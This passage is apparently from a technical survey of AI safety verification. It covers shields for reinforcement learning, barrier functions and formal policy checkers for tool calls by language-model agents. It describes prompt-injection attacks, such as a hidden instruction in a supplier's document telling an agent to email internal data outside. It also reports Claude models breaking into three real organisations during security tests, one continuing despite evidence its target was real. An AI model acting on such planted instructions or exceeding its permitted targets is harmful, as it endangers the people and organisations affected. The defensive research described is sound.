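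Training on a second task can reduce the number of shortcuts without any concept labels. Suppose each training image is labelled with the correct action for an ordinary car and the correct action for an ambulance in an emergency. An empty road gives "go, go", a red light alone gives "stop, go", and any scene with a pedestrian gives "stop, stop". To fit both labels, the network must report the first two scenes correctly, and it can confuse only "pedestrian" with "pedestrian and red light". This reduces the 26 shortcuts to three, and none of them makes the network miss a pedestrian. In the 2023 experiments, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 0 when trained on the sum of two digits alone to 99.8 when trained on both the sum and the product. The method still requires someone to find a suitable second task and collect labels for it.

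Another remedy is to give each network only part of the image. If one network saw only the traffic light and another only the people, neither network's output could depend on the other's object, and the driving example would have no shortcuts left. But this requires locating the traffic light and the people first. Hand-drawn boxes are rarely available, and automatic detectors make mistakes.

Some methods need no extra labels, but they exclude fewer shortcuts. For example, developers can require that a second network can redraw the image from the first network's concepts. This prevents the first network from reporting a 3 and a 5 as the same digit, but it could still swap them, because the swapped concepts contain all the information needed to redraw the image.

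If shortcuts remain, a system can still signal which concepts are unreliable. The bears method trains five to ten concept networks to predict the right labels and rewards them for disagreeing about the concepts. When a pedestrian appears, half of the networks might report only a pedestrian and half only a red light. Each concept then has a probability of 0.5, and an ambulance could stop because of that uncertainty. But the system has to track combinations of concepts. If it stored only the two probabilities and treated them as independent, it would assign a probability of 0.25 to an empty road, which none of the networks reported. NeSyDM (2026) represents the combinations within a single model, and its concepts were at least as accurate as those of bears on unfamiliar data.

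### Concepts defined by a second network

Instead of repairing the concepts inside a car's network, an engineer can take the meaning of "pedestrian" from a separate network. Xuan Xie, Kristian Kersting and Daniel Neider proposed specifications of this kind in 2022. With f for the car's network and q for a pedestrian detector, a requirement could be

> for every image x, if q(x) = "pedestrian", then f(x) = "stop".

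Because q and f take the same pixels as input, a verifier can join them into one network and search for an image on which q indicates a pedestrian and f outputs "go". This can avoid the embedding gap for cameras, since the requirement no longer needs a formula for how a street scene becomes an image. Unlike a camera surrogate, q maps images to concepts.

If the verifier finds no such image, the car stops whenever q reports a pedestrian. It can fail to stop for a real pedestrian only if q has missed that person, so

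> P(car does not stop | pedestrian) ≤ P(q reports no pedestrian | pedestrian).

If q misses two pedestrians in 100, the proof does not guarantee that the car will stop for those two, though the car may still do so. The miss rate has to come from tests on labelled images, so the claim about real pedestrians is statistical and applies only to streets like those in the tests.

The two networks may also make the same mistakes. If both learned from similar photographs, both may miss a person in a dark coat at dusk. The proof does not cover that case, even though the car may then fail to stop. In the extreme case, f consists of q followed by the rule "stop if q reports a pedestrian". The requirement then holds whatever q has learned. If q has swapped pedestrians and red lights, the verifier has proved only that the car stops at red lights.

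Errors in the other direction make proofs fail. If q classifies an image that looks like static as containing a pedestrian and f outputs "go", the verifier returns a counterexample that no camera would produce.

A separate detector still has advantages. Engineers can test it thoroughly once, use it to check many different cars, and train it on different data to make shared mistakes less likely. But they would need a new detector for every concept in their requirements.

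A vision-language model avoids that work. It is trained on captioned images and can score how well any caption fits an image. In 2024, Ravi Mangal and colleagues used such a model to define concepts for verification. An engineer could, for example, count an image as containing a pedestrian if "a street with a pedestrian" scores higher than "an empty street". Suppose these captions score 0.31 and 0.27 for a person crossing at noon, but 0.28 and 0.29 for the same person at dusk. A requirement about pedestrians would then cover the person only at noon. Slightly rewording the captions could also change which images the requirement covers.

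Vision-language models cover many more concepts than a detector, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such large models can get even basic concepts wrong. The models are also much too large for verifiers to handle, so a practical check needs a simpler, learned link between the vision-language model and the car's network. Errors in that link can also invalidate the result.

Zheng and colleagues, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that a perception component report a label such as "pedestrian" together with its evidence, the place and time it applies to, an estimate of its uncertainty, and the conditions under which it is reliable. If those conditions do not hold, the component should report "unknown". A planner could then slow down for an unknown object as it would for a person. This would help with fog or a damaged camera, but it would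 not reveal a swap, because networks that have learned shortcuts tend to be confident about the wrong concepts.

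## Blocking unsafe actions as the system runs

An engineer who cannot prove that a network is safe on every input may still be able to check each action just before the system carries it out. A small program uses a model to work out whether the network's chosen action could lead to harm, and replaces the action if so. At the railway crossing, such a filter would overrule any order to raise the gate while a train is within 1,000 metres. The three-row proof for the written rules would then hold for any controller, including a network too large to verify, as long as the filter has its own distance sensor.

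The engineer only has to prove that the filter is correct for its model. The filter can be much simpler than the network because it does not need to encode how to do the task. But it enforces only requirements about what must never happen, so it does not make the gate open again.

### Building a shield

Researchers call such a filter a shield when they compute it from a requirement and a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards and so tends to try dangerous actions. In one example, the agent has to learn when to open the valve that fills a 100-litre hot-water tank so that the heater uses little energy. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off 0 to 1 litres per second.

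The construction starts with a requirement in temporal logic. The tank must never run dry or overflow:

> □(level > 0) ∧ □(level < 100).

Two further formulas require the valve to stay in each new position for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The engineer then writes an abstract model with the possible water levels and the limits on the flows. It leaves out the heater, which does not affect safety.

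A program then treats the problem as a game. The controller chooses the valve position, the environment chooses any flows within the limits, and the controller loses if it breaks the requirement. The program solves the game, which has 602 states, in advance by working backwards. It first marks the states that break the requirement. It then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. For example, it marks a tank at 97 litres whose valve opened one second ago, because the valve must stay open for two more seconds and could let in 4 litres in that time.

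The shield is a table of the actions that cannot lead to a marked state. For a valve that has held its position for three seconds, with levels in whole litres, it looks like this:

| Valve now | Level | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | Open |
| Closed | 2 to 93 | Open or stay closed |
| Closed | 94 to 99 | Stay closed |
| Open | 1 to 3 | Stay open |
| Open | 4 to 97 | Close or stay open |
| Open | 98 or 99 | Close |

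The valve must not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because it could let in 6 litres before it can close again. It must not close when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can reopen.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. A shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions or correct the agent's choice. Correction also works with a finished network that nobody can retrain. A shield that corrects choices has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield corrected.

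The researchers tested shields on the tank, two small grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest. The shielded agents met their requirements, did at least as well at their tasks as unshielded ones, and in most cases learned faster.

### When some risk is unavoidable

This kind of shield blocks every action that has any chance of ending badly, however small. Among moving vehicles, that could rule out nearly everything a robot might do. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compared probabilities. Let η(s, a) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state that the system can still achieve after taking action a in state s. The shield allows a if

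> δ · η(s, a) ≤ the smallest η in state s,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. An action may thus be at most 1/δ times as risky as the safest one. If three actions have risks of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5 and δ is 0.5, the left-hand sides are 0.005, 0.01 and 0.25. The first two actions pass and the third does not. With δ = 1 only the safest action passes, and with δ = 0.02 or less all three do.

The rule is relative, so it always allows at least one action. If the risks were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, a fixed limit of 0.05 would block every action. The relative rule would still allow the safest one, but with δ = 0.5 it would also allow the riskiest, since half of 0.9 is less than 0.6. Jansen and colleagues note that the shield can switch to allowing only the safest actions in critical situations. If one action has no risk, the rule blocks every action that has any.

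The researchers tested the method on Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and must avoid ghosts. They learned how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes. The safety model does not need to record which dots remain, and for one maze this cut the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the scalability of shields to modelling only the part of the world that matters for safety. Even so, the shield could look only ten steps ahead. The table shows averages over 300 training games:

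| Ghosts | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield | Score, no shield | Score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

With three or four ghosts, ten steps were too few to keep the player from being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16 to 71 per cent. In both tests a collision lost 500 points, so avoiding danger also helped the score. Tasks with rewards close to the danger are a harder test.

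### Why checking each action does not limit the total risk

The number η(s, a) is calculated on the assumption that the system acts as safely as possible from the next step on. An agent that keeps choosing the riskiest allowed action breaks this assumption, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that no shield can fully solve this problem. Suppose a robot has an equal chance of arriving at a north door or a south door. At either door it can wait, which is safe, or drive through, with a 2 per cent chance of a collision. The requirement allows a total risk of 1 per cent. A policy that drives through at either door alone meets the requirement, but one that drives through at both has a risk of 2 per cent.

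When the robot is at the north door, the shield cannot determine what the robot would have done at the south door. Blocking the robot may interfere with an acceptable policy, but letting robots through at both doors allows an unacceptable one. Heck and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can always enforce the limit without ever interfering with an acceptable policy.

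They propose a shield that gives up some permissiveness to keep the guarantee. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it adds the actions that the agent proposed, as long as even the worst policy it would then allow stays within the limit. In the example, the shield comes to let the robot drive through the first door it tries, and keeps the other blocked. The table compares this "online" shield with two others on agents trained without considering safety. The additive shield is a variant of Jansen's rule that compares risks by their difference. Each cell gives the risk of reaching an unsafe state, then the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

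| Task | Risk limit | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Additive shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% |
| Drone delivery | 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% |
| Slippery corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.0%, 20% |

In the first two tasks, the additive shield allowed every action and the risk stayed above the limit. The online shield kept the risk within the limit in all three tasks and allowed more actions than the zero-risk shield. It checked at least 700 actions per second in the speed tests. Its guarantee requires a model with the exact probability of every transition.

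### Barrier functions and backup controllers

Shields of this kind suit worlds with a finite list of states. For continuous quantities such as speed, control engineers often use a *control barrier function*. This is a function h of the state x that is zero or more in the states the engineer accepts as safe and negative elsewhere. If the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under the action u, then u passes the check when

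> ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. If the network's action fails the check, the filter substitutes the closest action that passes.

For the braking car from the closed-loop benchmark, a suitable function is h = d − v²/15.86, the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance at speed v. With a for the deceleration, which can be at most 7.93, the condition becomes

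> a ≥ 7.93(1 − αh/v).

Suppose α is 1 per second and the car is travelling at 10 metres per second. At 20 metres from the obstacle, the condition requires no braking. At 10.3 metres, h is 4 and the car must slow by at least 4.8 metres per second each second. At 6.3 metres, h is 0 and the car must brake fully. A larger α lets the network brake later. With α = 2, the minimum deceleration at 10.3 metres falls to 1.6 metres per second each second.

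With this filter, an allowed action is always available, because full braking satisfies the condition wherever h is zero or more. Finding a function that guarantees this is much harder for a walking robot. Researchers have trained neural networks to serve as safety certificates of this kind, but Delgrange objects that such methods rely on accurate or fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large domains. The inequality also assumes continuous control. A car whose controller updates every 0.05 seconds travels half a metre between updates at this speed, so the engineer has to add a margin.

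A *Simplex* design hands control to a different controller instead of adjusting the network's action. In the version that Zheng and colleagues recommend for systems with large AI models, a learned controller runs the system while a monitor checks for danger, and a verified safe controller takes over when necessary. For the car, the backup could brake fully. At 10 metres per second, the monitor would have to switch at about 7 metres to cover the stopping distance and the half-metre the car travels before the next decision.

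The proof covers the backup controller, the monitor and the model of the car, but not the learned controller. This approach works well if the system can always reach a safe state. A car can usually stop, although stopping on a motorway is dangerous. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state.

### Shields over learned models

All of these filters need a model, and often nobody knows the probabilities in it. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) had the system estimate them while the agent trained. The engineer supplies only the states and the possible transitions between them. The system counts how often each outcome follows each action, calculates a range for each probability, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 training episodes. If the estimated risk of an action is between 10 and 30 per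 cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a cautious shield uses the higher figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it.

A cautious shield treats an untried action much like one known to be dangerous. It may therefore block a safe action forever, because the agent never collects the data that would show it is safe. To avoid this, the researchers let the agent ignore the shield and act at random in 5 per cent of training steps, so those steps are unprotected.

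The gravity task rewards an agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later checkpoints are riskier. The shield normally allowed an action only if the agent could then, with at least 95 per cent probability, stay safe for the number of steps the shield looked ahead.

| Shield | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| True probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
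| Learned, 6 steps ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Learned, 50 steps ahead | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Learned, 100 steps ahead | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Learned, 200 steps ahead | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The shield with the true probabilities and the learned shield that looked 100 steps ahead were about equally safe, but the agent with the learned shield earned less than half as much reward because its shield wasn't given the probabilities in advance.

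A shield may fail if it doesn't look far enough ahead. In another task, the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding one, where it may slip at any of 100 steps. Learned shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead let it take the dangerous road, and 40.1 per cent of episodes ended unsafely. When the shields looked 100 or more steps ahead, no episodes ended unsafely, and the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. But errors in the model can accumulate over more steps when a shield looks further ahead.

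In an aircraft task, the share of unsafe episodes stayed at 8.3 per cent however many more than 25 steps ahead the shield looked. Usually no action met the 95 per cent safety threshold, so the shield allowed those it estimated to be nearly as safe as the safest one. This kept the agent on a mediocre route it had found early in training, which looked safer than less explored routes only because the shield had more data about it. Optimistic shields sometimes led to safer final policies because they let the agent explore.

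The default method for calculating the ranges has no statistical guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues also tried a method with one, but it needs more data, and its ranges sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. All their environments had 2,000 states or fewer. In 2025, Bethell and colleagues removed the need for a known list of states. Heck and colleagues report that this method uses a neural network to learn latent representations that separate safe actions from unsafe ones. This makes shields possible where nobody can write a model, but the shield then depends on a network that itself needs verifying.

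### Wrong states, wrong models and missing options

If a shield has the wrong state, it looks up the wrong row of its table. In the Seaquest experiment, the agent saw only images of the screen, but the shield took the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A real vehicle has no simulator to supply such values, and Zheng and colleagues warn that sensor noise and hidden parts of a scene inevitably carry over into a symbolic model.

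If the sensor's error has a known limit, the shield can allow only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the reading. With an error of up to 2 litres, the shield would let the tank's valve open only at readings up to 91 litres instead of 93, and close only at readings of at least 6 litres instead of 4. This kind of margin doesn't help when a perception network fails to report a pedestrian.

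The model can be wrong even when the readings are perfect. On a wet road that limits braking to 5 metres per second each second, the car needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but its barrier function still requires only 6.3 metres. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues allow every action once they detect behaviour that contradicts the model. The guarantee covers only environments that fit the model, so their game treats any behaviour that contradicts it as a win for the controller. It would be better for such behaviour to trigger an alarm or a backup controller.

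Too much caution can also undermine safety, because it pressures engineers to loosen the shield. Jansen and colleagues loosen it automatically, lowering δ when the agent stops making progress and restoring it when progress resumes. This can free a stuck robot, but it allows riskier actions whether or not the situation has become safer.

Finally, there may be no safe action left. If a person steps out 5 metres in front of a car travelling at 10 metres per second, the car cannot stop in time, but full braking would reduce the speed at impact to about 4.6 metres per second. A shield that compares only the probabilities of a collision would still allow the car not to brake, because the probability is 1 for every action. For the shield to require braking, the specification has to cover how severe each collision would be as well as whether one happens.

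## Checking a language-model agent's actions against written rules

A language-model agent acts by writing calls to software tools, such as an email service or a payment system. For example, `refund(order=7314, amount=480)` names a tool and gives values for its inputs. A checker can read such an action directly, whereas a car's shield first has to work out from sensors where the pedestrians are. Many companies already have rules for these actions in the policies they wrote for their staff.

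In most systems that check tool calls, a person or a language model translates the policy from prose into formal rules in advance. When the agent proposes a call, the system holds it back and turns the call and any relevant records into facts. A policy engine or a solver then checks whether the rules allow the call. The system carries out the call, refuses it, or returns it to the agent with a reason. This check runs outside the agent's language model, so its result does not depend on whether the model interprets the policy correctly or follows it.

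### A refund rule in logic

Suppose a shop's policy reads "Refunds up to 500 dollars are allowed within 30 days." The translator has to decide when the 30 days begin, and chooses the date of purchase. With a for the amount and d for the days since purchase, the rule is

> a refund is allowed exactly when a ≤ 500 and d ≤ 30.

A customer wants 480 dollars back on an order from 12 days ago. The system can check this with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a list of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. In SMT-LIB, the standard language for such solvers, the query is:

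```
(declare-const a Real)
(declare-const d Int)
(assert (= a 480))
(assert (= d 12))
(assert (not (and (<= a 500) (<= d 30))))
(check-sat)
```

The first two `assert` lines state the facts, and the third asserts that the refund breaks the rule. The solver returns `unsat`, which means the conditions cannot all hold, so the system allows the refund. For a refund of 520 dollars, the solver would return `sat`, and the system would refuse it.

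Two comparisons would have been enough here, but a solver also works when a fact is missing. If the shop has no purchase date, the engineer leaves out the line `(assert (= d 12))`. The solver then finds a value that breaks the rule, such as d = 31, so the system can ask for the date before it pays.

### Two refunds on one order

An hour later, the agent proposes another refund of 480 dollars on the same order. The facts are again a = 480 and d = 12, so the solver returns `unsat` as before. The shop has now refunded 960 dollars, although it meant to limit refunds to 500 dollars per order. The rule represents the amount and the number of days, but not earlier refunds.

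To fix this, the engineer adds the total already refunded on the order, r:

> a refund is allowed exactly when r + a ≤ 500 and d ≤ 30, and after each refund r increases by a.

The first refund passes because 0 + 480 is below 500, and the second fails because 480 + 480 is 960. If r starts at 0, it can never exceed 500, however many refunds the agent proposes. This proof assumes that every refund goes through the checker and that the system updates r before it checks the next one. If two calls arrive together and the system checks both while r is still 0, both pass.

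A policy engine from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had the same limitation when it became generally available in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers can write policies in ordinary language, which the service converts into a policy language called Cedar. A gateway between the agent and its tools then checks each call. AWS says the check takes milliseconds, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore tools-up for agentic AI software development*. InfoQ (2026) explains that Cedar evaluates each request separately and gives the same answer to the same request, whatever happened before. This makes policies easier to audit, but Cedar would allow both refunds unless the shop's software included the running total in each request.

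In August 2026, AWS added a language called Dogwood for rules about sequences of actions, such as requiring approval first or keeping a total under a limit. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that these rules can count and add up earlier events, but only within one session, a group of calls that carry the same identifier. If the customer comes back tomorrow and the shop's software starts a new session, the sum resets to zero and the second refund passes. A per-order limit must therefore use a total from the order's own record.

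### Rules about what influenced an action

Whether a call is acceptable can depend on what the agent read before making it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, give the example of an agent that has to summarise a supplier's document containing a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outsider. Emailing an outsider and reading an internal file may each be harmless, so a rule against either would block legitimate work.

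Their tool, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. The user writes rules in Datalog, a logical language developed for querying databases. The rule for this example is

> deny a if a sends data outside, a is tainted and a carries a secret.

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Secrecy spreads through the graph in the same way. The email depends on both the supplier's document and the internal file, so FORGE blocks it. Datalog always reaches a result on a finite set of facts, so the checker can't run forever.

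Palumbo and colleagues assume that the facts are accurate and that the policy expresses what the user wants. Like a plan validator, Datalog treats missing facts as false. If the logging software fails to record that the email depends on the supplier's document, the rule lets the email through. A rule that requires approval fails more safely, because a missing record of approval blocks the call. If the software records too many dependencies, the rule may block an email that the agent writes after reading both documents, even if the email contains nothing from either.

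On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, FORGE stopped attacks about as well as an existing method that tracks the flow of information, and the agents completed substantially more of their tasks.

### How well the checks work

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the system asks the user to confirm.

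An agent that writes and runs programs was given 750 risky instructions and tried to run code in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these, or 79 per cent. In two of the 25 risk categories, the agent's code did not contain the fault it had been told to include. Leaving out those categories raises the share flagged to 91 per cent. After inspecting the flagged programs, the researchers judged 58 of them harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

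The researchers also tested a household robot. Without rules, it completed up to 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it completed none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. For a self-driving car, the rules prevented violations in all eight test scenarios. Checking the rules' conditions added 1 to 3 milliseconds to agent runs that took 10 to 25 seconds. These results provide little evidence about unforeseen risks, because the researchers wrote the code agent's rules from the benchmark's descriptions of its risks.

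*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a formal proof. A language model turns the policy into a short Python function and a list of conditions the function must meet. A program verifier tries to prove that the function meets these conditions. The function then checks each action before the agent carries it out.

The researchers tested VeriGuard on a benchmark of attacks that try to divert an agent from its task. They compared it with a simpler guard, a language model that reads the same information and judges directly whether an action breaks the policy. The table shows averages over four kinds of attack:

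| Agent's model | Successful attacks, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, simple guard | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

Both defences reduced successful attacks to zero, so VeriGuard's advantage in this test was that it interfered less with the agent's work. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack rate reached zero before they added the formal proof. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how much the proof contributes to security.

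How a system responds to a rule violation also affects how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the whole task after a violation stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Blocking only the offending tool call let it complete 44.6 per cent of tasks. Telling the agent which rule it had broken, without blocking anything, raised this to 62.1 per cent, but 11.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. Blocking the call and giving the reason worked best, with 63.3 per cent of tasks completed and no successful attacks.

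In a separate test of rules about who may do what on websites, VeriGuard caught 99 to 100 per cent of forbidden actions, but the rules permitted 5 to 9 per cent of the actions it blocked.

In *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), GPT-4o extracts individual rules from long policy documents and translates them into temporal logic. When a web agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent finds the relevant rules and uses language models and other tools to decide which of their conditions are true. A program then checks each rule. ShieldAgent makes the final decision by weighting the rules by importance, using weights learned from examples, so an action can pass despite breaking a rule with a low weight. This makes the system more tolerant of badly translated rules, but it cannot guarantee that every rule will hold.

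The benchmark contains about 3,100 examples of web agents' behaviour. The table averages the results for attacks on the agent itself and attacks through web pages:

| Checker | Correct verdicts | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Broken rules identified | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o given the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o given one rule at a time | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 77.7 |
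| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 32.5 |

ShieldAgent was the most accurate, but it took 32 seconds, compared with a few milliseconds for AgentSpec. ShieldAgent is slower because it queries language models about ten times per example, whereas most of AgentSpec's conditions are short programs.

Chen and colleagues also had ShieldAgent check a web agent step by step and give it feedback. On average across six websites, the share of successfully completed tasks that followed the policy rose from 45 per cent to 64 per cent, so more than a third still broke a rule.

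### Errors in translating the policy

If the translation is wrong, a correct check enforces the wrong rule. Suppose the shop counts its 30 days from the date of purchase, but a language model translates the policy using the date of delivery. A customer buys a lamp on 1 March, receives it on 20 March and asks for a refund on 10 April. That is 40 days after purchase but only 21 after delivery. The solver correctly finds that 21 is less than 30, and the shop pays a refund that its policy forbids.

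VeriGuard's proof would not reveal this mistake if the language model used the delivery date in both the Python function and the conditions, because the proof shows only that the function satisfies the conditions. VeriGuard tries to prevent this by asking the user about ambiguities, but without a user it chooses the most plausible interpretation. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the soundness of the verification depends on a person confirming that the conditions express the intended policy. A language model also extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text at run time, so it could misread the amount of a refund even if the function encoded the rule correctly.

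Wang and colleagues measured the translation step separately by having OpenAI's o1 model write the AgentSpec rules. For the code agent, these rules stopped 87 per cent of the risky programs in the test set. Some rules failed because o1 generalised too little from its examples, so a rule protecting important files, for instance, might cover only the files named in the examples.

For the household robot, the paper's abstract gives a precision of 95.6 per cent and a recall of 71.0 per cent. By the usual definitions, about 4 per cent of the actions that the rules stopped were safe, and the rules missed 29 per cent of the dangerous ones. The paper's results table lists 95.6 per cent as the share of dangerous cases stopped, which conflicts with the recall figure. One rule wrongly allowed a kettle full of wine to go on the stove. Another was meant to prevent dangerous pouring but banned all pouring,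 including watering plants.

For the car, o1's rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios, while the handwritten rules prevented them in all eight. One law required the car to stay below 30 kilometres an hour in fog or rain, but o1's rule applied the limit only in the fast lane. A verifier would accept this rule as valid logic, because nothing in the formula shows that the law covers the other lanes.

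*interwhen* (2026) calls a translation sound if each checker's output matches its rule on every input, and complete if every rule in the policy has a checker. The terms have different meanings when applied to a verifier. Using the delivery date makes the shop's translation unsound. Leaving out a rule, such as one requiring refunds for cancelled orders to go to the original payment method, makes it incomplete. Instructions such as "prioritise customer satisfaction" are too vague to translate with confidence.

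Amazon's automated reasoning checks apply the same idea to what a chatbot tells its users. According to *VERAFI* (2025), the method behind them translates a policy into SMT-LIB rules and stores a plain-language version of each. A manager who cannot read SMT-LIB can review the plain version, but this helps only if the two versions mean the same thing. VERAFI itself puts both versions into a financial agent's prompt as guidance. That may improve the agent's answers, but the agent can still ignore a rule.

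The chatbot's answers also need to be translated into formal logic. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) treats this as a separate task and trains models on questions and answers about policies, paired with SMT-LIB translations. A language model also writes the reference translations, so a high score on such data could partly reflect misreadings that both models share.

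*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) translates requirements into temporal logic in two stages. A learned component produces an intermediate form, and a fixed procedure then converts this into logic while preserving its structure. The second stage is therefore reliable, but the learned component can still mistranslate the original sentence. Training also uses a verifier's results as rewards. This favours formulas that pass the verifier's checks, but those formulas may not match what the requirement's author meant.

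The shop could test its translation on cases that its staff have decided by hand. The lamp case would reveal the wrong date, because the staff would refuse the refund and the formal rule would allow it. The error would not show up if every order in the test set arrived on the day of purchase.

### Checking the call and checking what it does

All these systems check a proposed action before it happens, but most check only the call, not its effects. AgentSpec's rule for pouring, for example, lets an agent water a houseplant because the plant is on a list of objects that are allowed to get wet. The rule does not check whether the pot will overflow onto an electrical socket.

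AgentSpec's rules for programs check the source code for suspicious operations. A program's effects also depend on the computer's files and network connections, which may not appear in the code. A command to empty a folder might delete temporary files on one computer and the only copy of a customer database on another.

Checking an action's consequences requires a world model. For refunds, the model can be as simple as a statement that the total refunded, r, increases by the refund amount, a. The checker can then calculate the new total before any money moves. But the payment service might issue a refund and fail to confirm it. If the shop's software then leaves r unchanged and the agent tries again, the customer receives the money twice, even though the checker never calculated a total above 500 dollars.

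Physical systems need more elaborate models. In GURU, an engineering system that Grosvenor and colleagues built at their own company, a rules engine first checks each consequential action against fixed limits. A physics program that engineers have validated must then confirm the result. A command to move a satellite might stay within the engine's thrust limit but put the satellite on course for a collision. The rules engine would pass the command, but calculating the new orbit would reveal the danger.

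### When the assumed surroundings are wrong

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, the earliest in April. The models had to find hidden data on simulated computers and were told that there was no internet access.

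That statement was false, because a configuration error had left an internet connection open. According to a company statement in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm running the tests, knew about the error until additional monitoring revealed it in July.

The models generally mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. One stopped when it concluded that the system it had entered was real and unconnected to the test. Another continued after recognising that its target was probably real, and in some runs it did so because it reasoned that the company must still be part of the exercise. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The false instructions support that description, but the description fits less well where a model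 continued despite evidence that its target was real.

The failure was in the isolation of the test computers, but the same false assumption could also make a formal rule check approve forbidden actions. Suppose a rule allowed a model to act only on computers in the exercise, and the engineers had recorded as a fact that every reachable computer was part of the exercise. The checker would have approved actions against the three organisations by reasoning validly from that false fact.

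A safer checker would refuse any call to a computer not on a fixed list. The entries would have to identify particular machines, because names can be ambiguous. In one of the incidents, the fictional target company shared its name with a real internet domain, so a list of names could have matched both. Someone would also have to confirm that each entry led to a simulated computer. Anthropic has said it will check its testing partners' infrastructure more rigorously, which would directly test the assumption about the surroundings.

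## Guarantees that rest on a world model: the guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes controlling very capable AI systems with the same three parts the railway crossing needed: a world model, a specification and a verifier. The AI could not act directly, but would send each proposed action to a gatekeeper, which would release the action only with a proof that it is acceptably safe. The proof would concern the AI's outputs and their effects, so the AI's own network could stay unreadable.

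In the formal definition, the world model m gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next for each state and action. The specification ψ gives each policy π a score between 0 and 1 in that model, such as the probability that no accident happens. The verifier calculates or bounds this score, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

The model uses a set of distributions to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty can be expressed as a probability, such as a 30 per cent chance of rain. With Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, nobody has a sound basis for choosing a probability, so the model includes every possibility and the guarantee has to hold for all of them.

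### One action from proposal to release

Suppose an AI system schedules the charging of electric cars on a street whose cable can carry 500 kilowatts. Every half hour the system proposes a total charging power, a, and the houses draw another D kilowatts. Records from thousands of similar streets show that D exceeds 150 in at most 100 half-hours per million, and 200 in at most 5 per million.

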